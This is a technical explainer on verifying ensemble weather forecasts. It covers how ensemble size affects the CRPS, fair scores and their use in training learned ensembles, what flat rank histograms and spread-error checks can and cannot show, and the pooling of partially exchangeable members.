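Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, derived this formula for exchangeable members. If members are exchangeable, Δ is the same for every pair, including pairs with members that the centre has not run. They point out that without exchangeability, nobody could say how an additional member would affect the score. They consider the assumption justifiable for most ensembles whose members differ in their initial conditions. It could fail if a centre selects the starting states systematically and the differences persist through the forecast.

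The derivation also assumes that A is the same for every member, which requires uninformative labels. For example, if the outcome always equals member 1, an ensemble of member 1 alone has a CRPS of zero. Adding a second member raises the expected CRPS to Δ/4, even if the two members are exchangeable with each other.

The members need not be independent, however. Ferro and colleagues show that this also holds for the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and 1 if the event happens or 0 if it doesn't. Having only M members raises the expected score by (Q − R)/M, where Q is the probability that one member predicts the event and R is the probability that two given members both do. In the earlier example of cold and mild winter states, Q was 0.5 and R was 0.41, so the increase with ten members was 0.009. Wrongly treating the members as independent across all nights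 would make R 0.25 and overestimate the increase at 0.025.

If the outcome is exchangeable with the members, its expected distance from a member is the same as the distance between two members. Then A = Δ, so C_∞ = Δ/2 and

C_M = (1 + 1/M) C_∞.

| Members | Outcome outside the ensemble | Expected CRPS above that of an infinite ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.3% | 20% |
| 10 | 18.2% | 10% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 5% |
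| 50 | 3.9% | 2% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 1% |
| 200 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

For a calibrated Gaussian forecast with a standard deviation of 2 °C, an infinite ensemble would have an expected CRPS of 1.13 °C. The expected CRPS would be 1.15 °C with fifty members and 1.24 °C with ten.

The same calculation shows how much unequal weights worsen the expected score when labels are uninformative. If member i has a fixed weight wᵢ, the expected CRPS is C_∞ + (Δ/2) Σ wᵢ², the same as for 1/Σ wᵢ² equally weighted members. Five members with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 therefore have the same expected score as about 3.6 equally weighted ones. This result does not apply to weights estimated from real differences in members' skill, because the labels are then informative.

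### Leutbecher's 200-member experiment

Leutbecher's *Ensemble size* (2019) compared these expectations with a 200-member version of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, run to 15 days ahead at 29 km resolution. A 2017 talk by Leutbecher with the same title describes 92 forecasts from June to August 2016. Leutbecher estimated the infinite-ensemble score and compared it with the scores of ensembles of 2 to 200 members, using four upper-air variables in the middle and high latitudes of both hemispheres.

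The real ensemble followed the factor 1 + 1/M reasonably well. In practice, according to Leutbecher's summary for ECMWF, *How many ensemble members are desirable?*, going from 50 to 100 members would improve the CRPS by 1%, and cutting the ensemble to 20 would worsen it by 3%.

This agreement is only a weak test of calibration. For any ensemble with uninformative labels and exchangeable members, the exact factor is 1 + Δ/(2M C_∞), which equals 1 + 1/M only if Δ = 2C_∞. If Δ were 20% smaller than 2C_∞, the factor for 50 members would be 1.016 instead of 1.02, so an ensemble could be noticeably too narrow and still converge at nearly the expected rate.

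A small ensemble degrades forecasts of the tails more than forecasts of the distribution as a whole. In simulations with a Gaussian distribution, Leutbecher scored forecasts of the 98% quantile, the value the outcome should exceed only 2% of the time. The score was 7% worse with 50 members than with infinitely many, and still 2% worse with 200. Someone who closes a bridge at a 2% risk of a dangerous gust would therefore benefit more from a larger ensemble than the average CRPS suggests.

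### The fair CRPS

Since a finite ensemble adds Δ/(2M) to the expected CRPS, one can estimate that amount from the members and subtract it. The average distance over all pairs of members is an unbiased estimate of Δ. Subtracting it, divided by 2M, gives the fair CRPS:

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The fair CRPS differs from the plain CRPS only in that M(M − 1) replaces M² in the second term. For the five members at 14, 15, 17, 18 and 21 °C with an outcome of 16 °C, the plain score was 2.2 − 68/50 = 0.84 °C, and the fair score is 2.2 − 68/40 = 0.5 °C.

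One can also compute the fair CRPS pair by pair. For each pair of members, take the distance from the outcome to the interval between them, counting zero if the outcome lies inside, and average over all pairs. Of the ten pairs here, only four fail to enclose 16 °C:

- 14 and 15 miss it by 1 °C
- 17 and 18 miss it by 1 °C
- 17 and 21 miss it by 1 °C
- 18 and 21 miss it by 2 °C

The total is 5, and dividing by ten gives 0.5 °C again.

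If members are exchangeable, every pair has the same joint distribution with the outcome, so the average over pairs in this version has the same expected value for 2 members, 50 or infinitely many. But if a centre adds a perturbation to member 1 and subtracts the same one from member 2, as the American centre once did with bred vectors, those two will tend to lie further apart than members 1 and 3. The expected fair CRPS of a two-member ensemble will then depend on which pair is used. In the 2017 talk, Leutbecher tested both of these pairs from ECMWF's ensemble and noted that the ensemble's perturbation method was not fully consistent with the exchangeability that fair scores require.

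Ferro and colleagues also estimate the score at any other ensemble size M′ by subtracting (M′ − M)/(2M′M) times the average distance between members. For the five temperatures above, the estimate for 50 members is 0.53 °C. Adjusting the scores of two ensembles to the same size shows whether one is better only because it is larger. *Predictive verification for the design of partially exchangeable multi-model ensembles* extends the adjustment to ensembles that combine several models.

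The fair CRPS needs at least two members because it compares pairs of members. For a calibrated ensemble, dividing the plain score by 1 + 1/M works even with one member, but this assumes that the outcome is exchangeable with the members, which is often what the forecaster wants to test.

The correction can save a lot of computing. Leutbecher tested changes to ECMWF's model, including different resolutions and a representation of model uncertainty, and examined how well fair scores from two to eight members predicted the change in a 50-member ensemble's CRPS. He concluded that two to four members may be enough for standard evaluations if the members are exchangeable. A research team could then test more versions of the model, or more dates, with the same computing time.

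### Why the plain CRPS favours narrow ensembles

Using the plain CRPS to choose between small ensembles can lead to the wrong choice. Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (2014), considers an outcome drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and members drawn independently from a Gaussian with the same mean. The members should also have a standard deviation of 1, but the expected plain CRPS is lowest when their standard deviation is only 0.38 for two members, 0.63 for four and 0.79 for eight. The same calculation gives 0.96 for 50 members. The expected fair CRPS is lowest at 1 for any ensemble with two or more members.

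The plain CRPS evaluates the pooled empirical distribution as a finished probability forecast. The best five values for such a forecast are the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles of the true distribution. Random draws cluster and leave gaps, which worsens the score, but less so if the draws lie closer together. The appropriate score therefore depends on the purpose. A user who will act on the raw pooled distribution should check it with the plain CRPS, because its finite-size errors are real errors for that user. A developer who wants to know whether the members come from the right distribution should use the fair CRPS.

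For ensembles already in use, the difference between the fair score and the ordinary score can be modest. When Ferro compared two seasonal rainfall forecasts, the fair score was 49 mm per month instead of 51 for ECMWF, and 39 instead of 42 for Météo-France. Both scores ranked the two systems in the same order.

Calibration checks need similar corrections for ensemble size. In a calibrated ensemble, the squared error of the ensemble mean is on average 1 + 1/M times the variance of the forecast distribution, because the mean of M members is uncertain. Comparing error and spread without allowing for this makes a calibrated ten-member ensemble look too narrow. Checking several quantities together makes the problem worse. Baran and Leutbecher (2025), in *Fair Box ordinate transform for forecasts following a multivariate Gaussian law*, simulated 10,000 calibrated ten-member forecasts of three related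 quantities. A standard calibration histogram was heavily skewed, while a version that accounted for ensemble size was flat.

### Members that depend on one another

A score is fair in Ferro's sense if its expected value is best when members and outcome have the same distribution. An unbiased estimate of an infinite ensemble's score does not always meet this definition. The fair CRPS does if the members are independent given the state of the forecasting system. Correlations that arise only because all members share the same day's weather do not make it unfair, but other kinds of dependence, such as a shared random error, may.

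Ferro shows that no single useful score is fair for every exchangeable ensemble. In the extreme case, all members are copies of one run, so the ensemble effectively has only one member and no useful fair score exists. If the correlation between members is constant and known in advance, one can sometimes adjust the score for it. If the correlation is instead estimated from the ensemble under evaluation, the adjusted score is no longer fair.

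This matters because some correction methods make the members depend on one another. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, first studied a method that scales the ensemble mean by one factor and each member's deviation from that mean by another. The simulated forecasts were already perfectly calibrated, so both factors should have been 1. With three members, the factors that minimised the expected fair CRPS were 0.75 for the mean and 2.37 for the deviations. The fair CRPS fell from 0.56 to 0.45, but the spread became 2.4 times the typical error. With 50 members, the spread was still 4% too large.

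The corrected members remain exchangeable, and their labels remain uninformative, but each is corrected using the mean of the same three members. Conditional on the predictable signal, stretching their deviations from that mean makes them negatively correlated, like balls drawn from a small urn without replacement. They lie further apart than independent draws from the same distribution would, so the fair CRPS overestimates their spread and comes out too low. Adding a fourth member would change the mean and therefore all the corrections, so the infinite ensemble whose score the formula is meant to estimate doesn't exist.

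Roberts found the same problem with a neural network that corrects each member using information from all the others. Trained with the fair CRPS on nine-member forecasts of weekly temperature, it produced a spread about 20% larger than the error. With three training members, the spread was 2.8 times the error. The network trained on nine members seemed to improve nine-member forecasts of departures from normal temperatures, but appeared to make 100-member forecasts slightly worse. A second network processed each member separately, using information from several forecast weeks instead of from other members. Its results were nearly the same whether Roberts trained it with three members or nine, and whether he applied it to nine or 100.

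### Training learned ensembles with fair scores

Fair scores have become important for training learned weather models because running many members at every training step takes a lot of computation. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe the model that led to ECMWF's learned ensemble. For each training date, they started a few copies of the model from the same analysis, gave each copy independent random noise, and scored the forecasts together against the later analysis. They then adjusted the model to lower the score. They used four members at a grid spacing of about 110 km and only two at 30 km.

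Two members would be far too few with the plain CRPS, since in Ferro's Gaussian example the spread that scores best would be only 38% of the correct one. The fair CRPS avoids this, but if all members except one equal the outcome exactly, the remaining member can take any value without changing the score. For example, with two members at 16 and 40 °C and an outcome of 16 °C, the fair CRPS is zero. Exact ties are rare in principle, but learned models often compute with low-precision numbers, and rounding makes ties more likely.

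Lang and colleagues therefore mixed the two scores:

almost fair CRPS = 0.95 × fair CRPS + 0.05 × plain CRPS.

The small plain part penalises the stray member. It also means the score slightly favours narrow ensembles again, but in the same Gaussian example the best-scoring spread is still 95% of the correct spread with two members and 98% with four.

In 50-member forecasts from February to September 2024, the model improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by 5–20% for most upper-air variables, but it was often worse in the stratosphere.

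Outside the tropics, however, it already had the excessive spread that Lang and Magnusson later reported for the operational version. Lang and colleagues suspected the same cause, the singular-vector perturbations in the starting states. During training, every member started from the same analysis, so the learned noise may also have had to account for errors in the starting state. If so, adding perturbed starting states would count some of that uncertainty twice. In first tests, changing the size of the perturbations improved the match between spread and error. A fair score helps a model learn the right spread for the conditions it was trained under, but can't guarantee the right spread when the starting states change.

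Later models have kept the method with small changes. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) trained a version of the ECMWF model with the same 95% mixture, and also scored the forecasts at several spatial scales during training. *IRENE* (2026), which forecasts rain over Italy from radar images, trains with ten members and adds a penalty for unrealistic jumps from one image to the next.

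Cheon used the fair CRPS with only two members for part of the training of Sonny-ENS, which gets its randomness from dropout. The finished system combines three networks with 17 members each. In 2022 it had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 96% of 570 combinations of variable and lead time. After correction for ensemble size, the spread of Sonny-ENS averaged 99% of the ensemble mean's error over the first ten days.

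## Whether the outcome behaves like one more member

A forecaster can weight the members equally if their labels are uninformative, but using the members' raw values also requires the outcome to behave like one more member. Forecasters usually test this with a rank histogram. If the members are exchangeable with the outcome, the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. Some badly calibrated ensembles also have flat histograms, so a flat histogram does not prove exchangeability.

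### Why exchangeability makes the histogram flat

Bröcker and Kantz prove the first claim by counting orders, as in the earlier calculation of how often the outcome falls outside the ensemble. Relabelling the variables turns any order of the M + 1 values into any other, so under exchangeability all orders are equally likely. If no values are tied, the outcome takes each position in the same number of orders, so each position has probability 1/(M + 1).

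If ensemble members are exchangeable with the outcome, seeing all the values without their sources doesn't help you pick out the outcome. Suppose you see the temperatures 14, 15, 16, 17, 18 and 21 °C and know only that five come from an ensemble and one from a thermometer. Each value has a 1/6 chance of being the thermometer's, however unevenly the values are spaced.

The proof doesn't require independence, and Bröcker and Kantz use this to justify a test for forecasts of several quantities, such as the temperatures at 20 stations. Each member is then a point in 20 dimensions, and such points have no natural order. In 2004, Hansen and Smith proposed leaving out each of the M + 1 points (the M members and the outcome) in turn and measuring the minimum spanning tree of the rest, which is the shortest network of lines connecting them. The forecaster ranks the length without the outcome among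 the M lengths without one of the members. These lengths depend strongly on one another because any two trees share all but one of their points. But the lengths are exchangeable whenever the points are, so the histogram of this rank should also be flat.

### Opposing errors that cancel

Thomas Hamill warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that unreliable ensembles can produce flat histograms. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, turned Hamill's example into a simulation with 10,000 cases. In each case the outcome comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and μ itself varies from case to case like a standard Gaussian variable. An ideal forecaster would issue exactly that distribution. Hamill's forecaster issues one of three wrong ones, each with probability 1/3:

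| Forecast | Mean | Variance | Chance that the outcome falls in the forecast's lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | μ + 0.5 | 1 | 21.7% |
| Too low | μ − 0.5 | 1 | 3.7% |
| Too wide | μ | 1.69 | 4.8% |
| Average of the three | | | 10.1% |

A calibrated forecast would have 10% in the last column. With the biased forecasts together, too many outcomes fall at the two ends of the histogram. With the wide forecasts, too many fall in the middle, and the errors almost cancel. Gneiting and colleagues find that the cumulative frequencies differ from those of a perfectly flat histogram by at most 0.0032, which is too little to notice in 10,000 cases. Yet someone who acts on a stated 10% risk of a low outcome faces a 22% risk on some days and a 4% risk on others.

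If the forecaster issued only the two biased forecasts, 12.7% of outcomes would fall in the lowest tenth and 12.7% in the highest. The histogram would have the U shape that people usually take as a sign of too little spread, even though every forecast had the right spread.

A forecaster who draws each day's members from the long-term distribution, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2 in the simulation, also gets a flat histogram. Over all cases, the members and the outcome are then independent draws from the same distribution, so they are exchangeable. Exchangeability with the outcome therefore ensures calibration over all cases, but it does not make a forecast sharp.

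### Three conditions and the spread-error difference

Dirkson and Buehner describe a more general way for errors to cancel, using only means, variances and covariances. They calculate these over all forecast cases at one place and lead time, and call them climatological. Let each member have mean μ_x and variance σ_x², and let the outcome have mean μ_y and variance σ_y². Let c_xx be the covariance between two members and c_xy the covariance between a member and the outcome. Exchangeability with the outcome then requires three equalities:

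1. The climatological means are equal: μ_x = μ_y.
2. The climatological variances are equal: σ_x² = σ_y².
3. The covariances are equal: c_xx = c_xy.

If the variances are equal, the third condition means that the correlation r between two members equals the correlation R between a member and the outcome. Meteorologists call R actual predictability and r potential predictability, because r measures how well the ensemble predicts its own members. For jointly Gaussian variables, the three conditions are also sufficient.

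Weather centres often check only whether the spread of the ensemble matches the error of its mean. To see what this check can establish, start with the expected squared difference between two members, which is 2(σ_x² − c_xx). The ensemble variance, computed with M − 1 in the denominator, is half the average squared difference over all pairs. Its expected value is therefore

S = σ_x² − c_xx.

The ensemble mean has variance c_xx + S/M and covariance c_xy with the outcome, so its expected squared error is

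E = (μ_x − μ_y)² + c_xx + S/M + σ_y² − 2c_xy.

In a calibrated ensemble, E should be (1 + 1/M)S. The expected spread-error difference is

(1 + 1/M)S − E = (σ_x² − σ_y²) − 2(c_xx − c_xy) − (μ_x − μ_y)².

Forecasters usually take a positive difference to mean too much spread and a negative difference to mean too little. The difference is zero when all three conditions hold, but also when violations of them cancel. If there is no mean bias, it is zero whenever σ_x² − σ_y² = 2(c_xx − c_xy). Hamill's forecaster nearly satisfies this equation, with 0.40 on the left and 0.33 on the right.

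### Flat histograms with the wrong variance

Dirkson and Buehner simulated three Gaussian ensembles that satisfy the spread-error check but not the three conditions. Each had 50 members and 100,000 cases. The outcome had mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.90 with each member.

| | Biased ensemble | Exaggerated ensemble | Muted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member mean | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Member variance | 1.09 | 4.00 | 0.60 |
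| Covariance between members | 0.94 | 3.30 | 0.50 |
| Covariance with the outcome | 0.94 | 1.80 | 0.70 |
| Correlation between members | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Rank histogram | sloped and domed | flat | flat |

The rank histogram revealed the problem with the biased ensemble, whose extra variance had offset its bias in the spread-error difference. The same offset could occur at a centre that increased its ensemble's spread to compensate for a bias. The exaggerated and muted ensembles passed both tests, although their members varied far too much or too little.

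On individual days the faults are large. When the exaggerated ensemble has a mean of 3, the expected outcome is 1.6, which is lower than about 95% of the members. When the muted ensemble has a mean of 1, the expected outcome is 1.4, which is higher than about 89% of the members.

The histograms are nevertheless flat because the outcome's rank depends only on the members' deviations from their mean and on the difference between the outcome and that mean. In a Gaussian ensemble with exchangeable members and uninformative labels, the deviations are independent of both the ensemble mean and the outcome. Every rank is therefore equally likely if the difference averages zero and has the same variance as in a calibrated ensemble, even if most of the difference could have been predicted from the ensemble mean.

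The problem showed up in reliability diagrams, which group forecasts of an event by the probability they gave it and plot how often the event happened in each group. Dirkson and Buehner made these diagrams for outcomes above the median, the upper tercile (exceeded in a third of cases) and the 95% quantile. The exaggerated ensemble predicted outcomes above the two higher thresholds too often, especially the 95% quantile, and the muted ensemble predicted them much too rarely. Outcomes exceed the 95% quantile in 5% of cases, but the member variances imply an average forecast probability of 21% in the exaggerated ensemble and 1.7% in the muted one.

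Both ensembles gave probabilities of exceeding the median that were too close to 50%, because their members agreed with one another less than they agreed with the outcome. A centre that checked only its forecasts of above- or below-normal temperatures would miss an error in the variance, because doubling every member's departure from the median leaves each member on the same side.

Dirkson and Buehner then varied both the members' standard deviation, from a quarter to four times the correct value, and the difference between r and R. When the variance and covariance errors balanced, the spread-error difference was about zero and the rank histogram was flat. The reliability component of the CRPS, which measures how much miscalibration adds to the score, was also about zero.

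### When more spread is the wrong remedy

Forecasting centres use these checks to adjust their ensembles, so a wrong diagnosis can make forecasts worse. For example, suppose the outcome has variance 1, the members have variance 4, and r and R are both 0.9. The expected ensemble variance is 0.4, but the squared error of the mean is about 1. The rank histogram is U-shaped, and the ensemble appears to have too little spread.

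Yet halving every member's departure from the long-term mean makes this ensemble perfectly calibrated. The ensemble variance falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and the error also falls. The members looked too close together only because the whole ensemble was too far from the long-term mean.

A centre that trusted the histogram might instead add independent noise with variance 0.6 to each member. This would flatten the histogram and close the gap between spread and error, but also raise the members' climatological variance from 4 to 4.6. Dirkson and Buehner conclude that a diagnosis of too much spread generally gives the right direction for a correction. A diagnosis of too little spread can be wrong when the members' climatological variance is wrong.

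They found the same kind of balance in Canada's operational ensemble. They compared its five-day forecasts of temperature at 925 hPa, roughly 800 m above sea level, with Canadian analyses for North America from 12 July to 12 September. In much of the southeastern United States, the forecasts had a substantially larger climatological variance than the analyses, but the covariance difference offset this excess. After they subtracted the mean bias, the spread-error difference was statistically consistent with zero and the rank histogram was approximately flat. The ensemble still overestimated the probability of temperatures above the 95% quantile.

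Dirkson and Buehner highlighted this region because the errors cancelled there, so the case shows that an operational ensemble can have this hidden fault but not how common it is. Two summer months also contain few independent weather situations. However, Dirkson and Buehner report that the variance and covariance errors usually had the same sign elsewhere and for other variables and heights, which is necessary for them to cancel.

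The proposed diagnostic reports three numbers for each place and lead time: μ_x − μ_y, σ_x² − σ_y² and r − R. When the outcome is an observation, the calculation also allows for observation error. In the example with member variance 4, the numbers are 0, 3 and 0, which correctly show that the members vary too much. After the centre adds noise, they become 0, 3.6 and −0.06, so the diagnostic detects the damage even though the histogram is flat. However, it covers only means, variances and correlations, which don't fully describe a quantity such as daily rainfall.

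### Separate histograms for different situations

A forecaster can also look for hidden errors by sorting the cases into groups, which statisticians call stratification, and drawing a rank histogram for each group. The exaggerated ensemble has a flat histogram over all cases, but grouping them by low, middling or high ensemble mean would give three clearly uneven histograms. The outcome would lie mostly among the upper members in the low group, among the middle members in the middling group, and among the lower members in the high group.

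Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2012), in *Rank histograms of stratified Monte Carlo ensembles*, study such histograms for members that are random draws from a distribution. Grouping cases by the members themselves can make a perfect ensemble look faulty. Suppose two members and the outcome are independent standard Gaussian draws, and a forecaster keeps only the cases in which the ensemble mean is above zero. The outcome is then lowest with probability 1/2, in the middle with probability 1/3 and highest with probability 1/6. The histogram slopes as it would if the ensemble were too high, but only because the forecaster selected cases in which the members happened to come out high.

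This selection effect is strongest in small ensembles with little predictability. If the M members and the outcome are exchangeable and Gaussian, with correlation r between any two of them, the expected outcome is a fraction r/(r + (1 − r)/M) of the ensemble mean, with both measured from the long-term mean. With 10 members and r = 0.2, the fraction is 71%, so grouping by the ensemble mean would be quite misleading. With 50 members and r = 0.83, it is 99.6%, so selection can't explain the large discrepancies in the exaggerated and muted ensembles.

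Bröcker and Kantz show that a reliable ensemble has a flat histogram in any group defined by the state of the forecasting system. A forecaster can safely form the groups using something known before the members are drawn, such as the season. The forecaster can also set aside a few members, use their mean to form the groups, and rank the outcome among the others. If all the members are exchangeable with the outcome, the remaining members are still exchangeable with it within each group.

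Grouping also requires more data. Splitting a year of daily forecasts into ten groups leaves about 36 cases in each, fewer than the 51 positions in the histogram of a 50-member ensemble. The forecaster would have to merge neighbouring positions or collect several years of forecasts.

### Reweighting the sorted members

The members of the simulated ensembles are exchangeable with one another, so their labels are uninformative, but the pooled distribution can still be biased, too narrow or too wide. Giving each label a fixed weight cannot correct these errors, so a forecaster has to change the members' values or weight the members by their rank when sorted by value.

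Wang, Tzeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators*, both correct the members and reweight them. They first use past errors to shift and stretch the members. In the more flexible version, this correction depends on the date and on the ensemble's own mean and spread. They then record where past outcomes fell among the corrected members, and give each member a weight roughly equal to the share of past outcomes that fell between it and the next lower member. If past outcomes were spread evenly over all positions, each of the M members would keep a weight of about 1/M.

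They tested the method on ECMWF's 50-member precipitation forecasts for the next 24 hours, using 3,649 forecasts from 2018–2022. They assigned about a third of these at random to each of three tasks: fitting the shift and stretch, setting the weights, and testing. The outcomes came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. For four grid cells covering Taiwan, where the original ensemble was mostly too narrow, the flexible version gave these averages:

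| Forecast | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Interval length |
|---|---|---|
| Original ensemble | 76.4% | 5.06 mm |
| Shifted and stretched | 86.6% | 6.19 mm |
| Also reweighted | 88.6% | 6.85 mm |
| Also smoothed | 92.8% | 7.43 mm |

Most of the improvement came from shifting and stretching, which alone lowered the average CRPS from 1.17 to 1.13 mm. Reweighting lowered it no further. Reweighting also can't extend the forecast beyond the highest member. The share of past outcomes that exceeded every member can't be assigned to any member, so the method drops it and rescales the other weights. Smoothing restores some probability beyond the extremes by putting a small Gaussian curve around each member.

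For average precipitation over Europe, the 90% interval of the original ensemble was slightly too wide, containing 92.9% of outcomes. Shifting and stretching made the histogram much flatter, reducing the measure of unevenness from 2.83 to 0.33. Reweighting then raised it to 0.91, so that step is evidently not always worth adding.

Dividing the cases at random probably makes the method look better than it is. Forecasts started every 12 hours and covered 24 hours, so consecutive cases overlap by 12 hours, and the same storm could appear in both the test data and the data used to fit the correction. A weather centre can fit its corrections only to past data, so a test on a later year would better show how the method performs in use.

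### Adjusting intervals as outcomes arrive

*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* updates its correction after each outcome, so it can follow seasons and other changes. To form a 90% interval, the method starts with the 5% and 95% quantiles of the ensemble, then moves both outwards by an amount c, or inwards if c is negative. Once the outcome is known, it changes c by

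η(miss − 0.1),

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the steps. A miss widens later intervals by 0.9η at each end, and a hit narrows them by 0.1η. One miss therefore balances nine hits. Adding up the steps over T forecasts shows that the miss rate is 10% plus the total change in c divided by ηT. If c stays within limits, the rate must approach 10% in the long run. This needs no exchangeability, either of the members or of the forecast cases.

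Asch and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of near-surface temperature and 12-hour precipitation from 2022 to 2024. They used 52 or 56 members from GenCast, 25 from AIFS ENS and 51 from NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines conventional atmospheric physics with learned components. They adjusted the intervals' quantile levels, rather than their values in degrees or millimetres, separately for each grid point, variable, lead time and coverage level.

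The original intervals were usually too narrow, though NeuralGCM's precipitation intervals were too wide at some levels. After adjustment, the average coverage of the five-day forecasts was almost exactly 90%. It was within one percentage point of the target after only days, and within a tenth of a point after about a month. The CRPS hardly changed. A conventional correction, which fitted a smooth distribution to the previous 30 days of forecasts and outcomes, also improved calibration but did not get as close to the target.

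Coverage was lower when Asch and colleagues looked only at days when the outcome exceeded the local 95% quantile for the date. The adjustment helped with extreme temperatures but made little difference to extreme precipitation. This test can't establish their conclusion that the models misrepresent the likelihood of extremes, because it selects days by their outcomes. Even the long-term distribution, which is calibrated in a stable climate, would fail the test, because its central 90% interval ends at the 95% quantile and so misses every selected outcome.

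Like a flat rank histogram, the long-run guarantee is an average over different weather situations. The exaggerated ensemble already has 90% of outcomes inside its 90% intervals, so this method would make no lasting change to them. The flexible correction that Wang and colleagues use could detect the fault, because it estimates the expected outcome from the ensemble mean and adjusts the spread separately.

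## Ensembles whose members are not all exchangeable

In the previous examples, every member had the same fault, but in many ensembles the centre knows before it runs a forecast that some members differ from others. One member may start from the unaltered analysis, two may use the same perturbation with opposite signs, or half may come from another model. Such an ensemble can still be partially exchangeable, meaning that some, but not all, relabellings leave its joint distribution unchanged.

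Weather centres still use several of these designs in 2026:

| Design | Examples | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control with perturbed members | ECMWF, Met Office, Canada | In use |
| Plus-minus pairs | American bred vectors, Huge Ensembles | Dropped by the American centre, still found in research |
| Fixed differences between members | Canada's odd and even members, Germany's COSMO-DE-EPS | Canada now varies parameters randomly; Germany has retired its system |
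| Runs from successive start times | Met Office UK and global ensembles | In use |
| Several models | NOAA's HGEFS | In use |

### What pooling does to two different groups

The law of total variance gives the width of a pooled distribution:

pooled variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group means.

Suppose half the members come from group A and half from group B. Temperature forecasts in both groups are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 °C, but the mean is −1 °C in group A and +1 °C in group B. The pooled variance is 2 °C², of which 1 °C² is the variance within each group and 1 °C² comes from the group means lying 1 °C either side of their midpoint. The central 90% interval is 4.6 °C wide, compared with 3.3 °C for either group alone.

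Whether the extra width helps depends on the outcome. With very large groups, the expected results are:

| Where the outcome comes from | CRPS, group A alone | CRPS, pooled | Inside A's 90% interval | Inside the pooled 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's distribution | 0.56 | 0.81 | 90% | 90% |
| A Gaussian midway between the groups, with standard deviation 1 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 74% | 98% |
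| Either group's distribution, with equal probability | 1.05 | 0.81 | 63% | 90% |

If group A's distribution is already correct, pooling the two groups makes the CRPS 43% worse. The pooled interval still contains 90% of outcomes, but only because it extends too far at the warm end and not far enough at the cold end, where almost all the misses occur. If the outcome is equally likely to follow either group, and nobody can tell which in advance, group A's distribution alone is much too narrow and pooling corrects this.

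In the middle row, the groups have opposite biases. Pooling cancels the biases in the mean, which improves the CRPS, but the offset between the groups adds unnecessary spread. Subtracting each group's bias before pooling would lower the CRPS further, to 0.56.

A general formula covers all three rows. Let C_A and C_B be the groups' own expected scores, Δ_A and Δ_B the expected distances between two members of the same group, and Δ_AB the expected distance between members of different groups. For large groups with equal weight,

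C_pooled = (C_A + C_B)/2 − ¼[Δ_AB − (Δ_A + Δ_B)/2].

The term in square brackets can't be negative, so the pooled score is always at least as good as the average of the two groups' scores. Here it improves on that average by 0.24. But pooling beats the better group only if this gain is larger than half the difference between the two groups' scores.

A constant difference between groups also adds the same variance every day. On a calm day when each group has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the 2 °C difference more than doubles the pooled standard deviation, to 1.12 °C. On a changeable day when each group has a standard deviation of 3 °C, the same difference raises the pooled standard deviation only to 3.16 °C. An ensemble could therefore have the right average spread but be far too wide on the days when the weather is most predictable.

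### The control member

Even in a perfectly designed ensemble, the control would be more accurate than the perturbed members, so its higher accuracy is not by itself evidence against them. Suppose the true state is scattered around the analysis with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecasting centre perturbs the analysis by exactly that amount. The truth and the perturbed members are then draws from the same distribution, so they are exchangeable. The control is at the mean of that distribution, so its mean squared error is half that of a perturbed member.

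Among 50 perturbed members, the control would rank 19th to 33rd about 97% of the time, whereas an exchangeable member would do so only 29% of the time.

Pooling the control with a large ensemble makes hardly any difference. In this idealised case, adding the control to 50 perturbed members lowers the expected CRPS from 0.5755 to 0.5751, while adding a 51st perturbed member would lower it to 0.5753. Adding the control also reduces the pooled variance by about 2%. The effect on the score is more noticeable with only four perturbed members, where adding the control gives an expected CRPS of 0.664 and adding a fifth perturbed member would give 0.677.

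These figures apply at the start of the forecast and for as long as errors grow roughly in proportion to their initial size. The control then gradually loses its advantage. Once the forecast has no predictive value, the control is one more possible weather state, with the same expected error as any other member.

ECMWF's advice to treat the control as an equally valid member is sensible for counting members above a threshold, but it would be poor advice for choosing a single run, because the control has the lowest expected error at short range.

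### Plus-minus pairs

In a plus-minus pair, one member starts from the analysis plus a perturbation p and its partner from the analysis minus p. If p and −p have the same distribution, all members have the same marginal distribution, but the covariance between partners differs from the covariance between members of different pairs.

If the analysis varies from day to day with variance 4 and the perturbations have variance 1, each member has variance 5. Two members from different pairs share only the analysis, so their covariance is 4 and their correlation is 0.8. Partners also have opposite perturbations, which lowers their covariance to 3 and their correlation to 0.6. Swapping the partners in a pair, or exchanging one whole pair for another, leaves the joint distribution unchanged, but separating partners changes it.

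*Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) uses such pairs with a learned weather model. Two model steps before each start date, the method adds random noise to the height of the 500 hPa surface, then breeds a perturbation over those two steps. It adds this perturbation, called a bred vector, to the analysis for one member and subtracts it for another. In tests on 2018 forecasts, centring the pairs on the analysis reduced the error of the ensemble mean.

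The improvement makes sense because the perturbations in each pair cancel, so the ensemble mean equals the analysis at the start. Independent perturbations would leave a small random error in the mean. If the perturbations are Gaussian and have the correct size, 50 paired members have the same expected CRPS at the start as about 85 independent ones. The pooled distribution is no wider than it should be, because every member has the right distribution. Pooling therefore works slightly better here than it would for fully exchangeable members.

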